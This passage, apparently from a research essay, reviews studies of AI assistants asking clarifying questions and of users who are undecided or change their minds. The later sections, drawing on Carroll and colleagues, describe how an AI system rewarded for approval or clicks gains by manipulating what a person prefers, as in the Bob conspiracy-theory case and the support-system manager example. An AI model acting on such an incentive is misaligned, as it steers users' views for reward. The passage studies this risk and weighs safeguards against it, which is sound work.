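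Between 60% and 70% of the questions got the answer "unknown". Questions about the user's region got it most often, 75 to 87% of the time, yet some models asked them very frequently. Asking a question still helped an AI search agent, which recovered 19.4% of the important facts from the vague query alone and 22.5 to 26.5% after one question, depending on which model asked it.

Someone who searches for the best universities for AI without naming a region may not care about the region, may assume the search covers their own country, or may have no view yet. The simulated user replies "unknown" in all three cases, so the reply doesn't show that a person was undecided. But a rate this high suggests that assistants will often ask people about things they never considered, and people will make up answers if the assistant insists.

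Huang and colleagues avoid this by requiring the model that rewrites the query to leave a point vague when the answer is "unknown", rather than fill in a value. The support system could likewise record "no view on this" instead of turning a hesitant reply into a policy.

Asking more questions also helped. With GPT-5.2 as the questioner, the share of conversations in which every answer was "unknown" fell from 62% with one question to 38% with two and 19% with three. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell only from 70% to 52% and then 41%. If each of Gemini's questions had independently had the same chance of success, the shares for two and three questions would have been 49% and 34%. Its later questions seem to have failed in the same conversations as its earlier ones, which fits its habit of asking about region.

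Assistants also have trouble telling why they are unsure. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) gave six language models factual questions, some of them ambiguous. By default, the models rarely asked for clarification or declined to answer. Showing a model ten of its own sampled answers improved its accuracy, but it still struggled to tell apart ambiguous questions, where it should ask for clarification, and questions where it lacked the facts, where it should abstain. The simulated users always had one meaning in mind, so the study did not test cases where the user hasn't settled on one.

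### Users who change their minds

A user may also have a clear intent that changes during the conversation. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with simulated users of this kind, who shop online or contact customer service at a shop or an airline. Their first request misstates what they want, and their goal may later change without their saying so. Sometimes the agent's question prompts the change. Each question also uses up some of the user's limited patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more.

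Asking helped most where mistakes had larger consequences. In the retail service tasks, an agent that never asked succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 72% for the best agent that asked. In tasks where the goal had changed, the rates were 33% and 62%. In online shopping, asking raised overall success only from 53% to 58%.

An agent that treats the first answer as permanent will fail with these users, much as the support system would if it stored one answer from the manager and applied it to every family. But the simulated users always have a definite goal, so an agent can find out their current one by asking at the right time. This won't work with someone who hasn't yet decided what they want.

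The benchmark also can't show whether asking more questions makes people change their minds more often. Each user has a fixed number of possible changes, and a change triggered by a question uses up one of them. Zhang and colleagues fixed the number so that agents wouldn't face more changes just because they asked more questions. With undecided people, the effect of questions on how often they change their minds is one of the main things we would want to measure.

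They also examined records of 16,596 real sessions with a commercial AI agent. Among the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. Those sessions needed more tool calls and received lower ratings on average. This shows that the problem is common outside simulations, but it doesn't show how many of the users were undecided.

### Why an assistant might settle the question for its user

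The main objection to helping undecided users is that an assistant can create the preference it claims to discover. If it shows the manager three policies and she picks one, its log will record a discovered preference, even if three other policies would have led her to a different view. DiscoverLLM's reward adds to the danger. On the simulator, an assistant earns a point only for revealing a requirement already in the tree. But if a company used the same reward with real people and counted every detail they accepted, an assistant would earn as much for talking a user into five details as for helping the user recognise five.

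*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the general problem. In its model, the reward for an action depends on the person's state of mind at the time, and the AI's actions can change that state. The main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one is worth −100 by his present standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and after that each one is worth +100 to him.

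Suppose a recommendation system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur. Showing him conspiracy theories at each of five steps scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300. Carroll and colleagues show that, by this measure, influencing him is always the best policy over any period longer than two steps. They argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly pursue this kind of objective.

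Bob's initial dislike gives him some protection, because the system incurs a loss at the start. An undecided person has no such protection. Suppose the support system gets one point each time the manager approves of how it handled a request. While she is undecided, she approves about half the time, so it gets about 50 points per 100 requests. If it persuades her to favour deletion and then always deletes, it gets about 100. It would get the same if it persuaded her to favour keeping the messages. So the reward gives the system no reason to prefer either view, but a strong reason to persuade her of whichever is easier to produce.

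### Safeguards and their costs

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change. Each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The table lists three of the safeguards they discuss alongside those from the other proposals.

| Safeguard | Cost | Difficulty with an undecided user |
|---|---|---|
| Leave options open until the person decides (Yudkowsky) | Delay | She may never decide |
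| Don't guess when wishes are too chaotic (Yudkowsky) | No help with the hardest questions | She may need help to reach a view |
| Offer several varied options (Kim and colleagues) | More to read | The assistant still chooses the list |
| Have the AI plan over a shorter period (Carroll and colleagues) | Can create other incentives to influence people | Influence can pay off at once |
| Judge outcomes by the person's initial preferences (Carroll and colleagues) | Can lock in views she would have outgrown | She may have none |
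| Allow only influence that is clearly desirable (Carroll and colleagues) | Often permits nothing except inaction | Her possible later views may disagree |

Planning over a shorter period protects Bob because the system would have no time to recover its initial loss. This protection does little for someone who accepts a suggestion immediately. DiscoverLLM's reward arrives within a single turn, so there is no long period to shorten.

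Judging an assistant by a user's initial preferences removes the reward for winning Bob over, but it can also keep people as they are. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that learned his preferences at that stage would encourage those patterns, even if he would certainly question them later. The manager's "initial preferences" would be her first answer. If the first request opened with the family's grief, the system would hold her to a yes produced by that opening line.

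Under the strictest safeguard, the system could not lead the manager towards deleting or keeping the messages, because she might later reject either influence. But it could limit itself to help she would probably accept whichever view she eventually formed. She would want to know what the law requires, read the best case for each side, and hear from families whose requests the company had granted or refused.

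This still leaves the system some influence, because it selects the families and decides which case she reads first. The company could let someone else choose the material and could also randomise the order. Kim and colleagues found that language models' suggestions tend to resemble each other, so even a model that offers several options may leave out the one a user would have liked best. Randomising won't fix this. If many companies relied on the same model, their undecided managers could all choose from much the same short list. The system should therefore also let the manager write her own policy, and preferably ask her to try before it shows her its suggestions.
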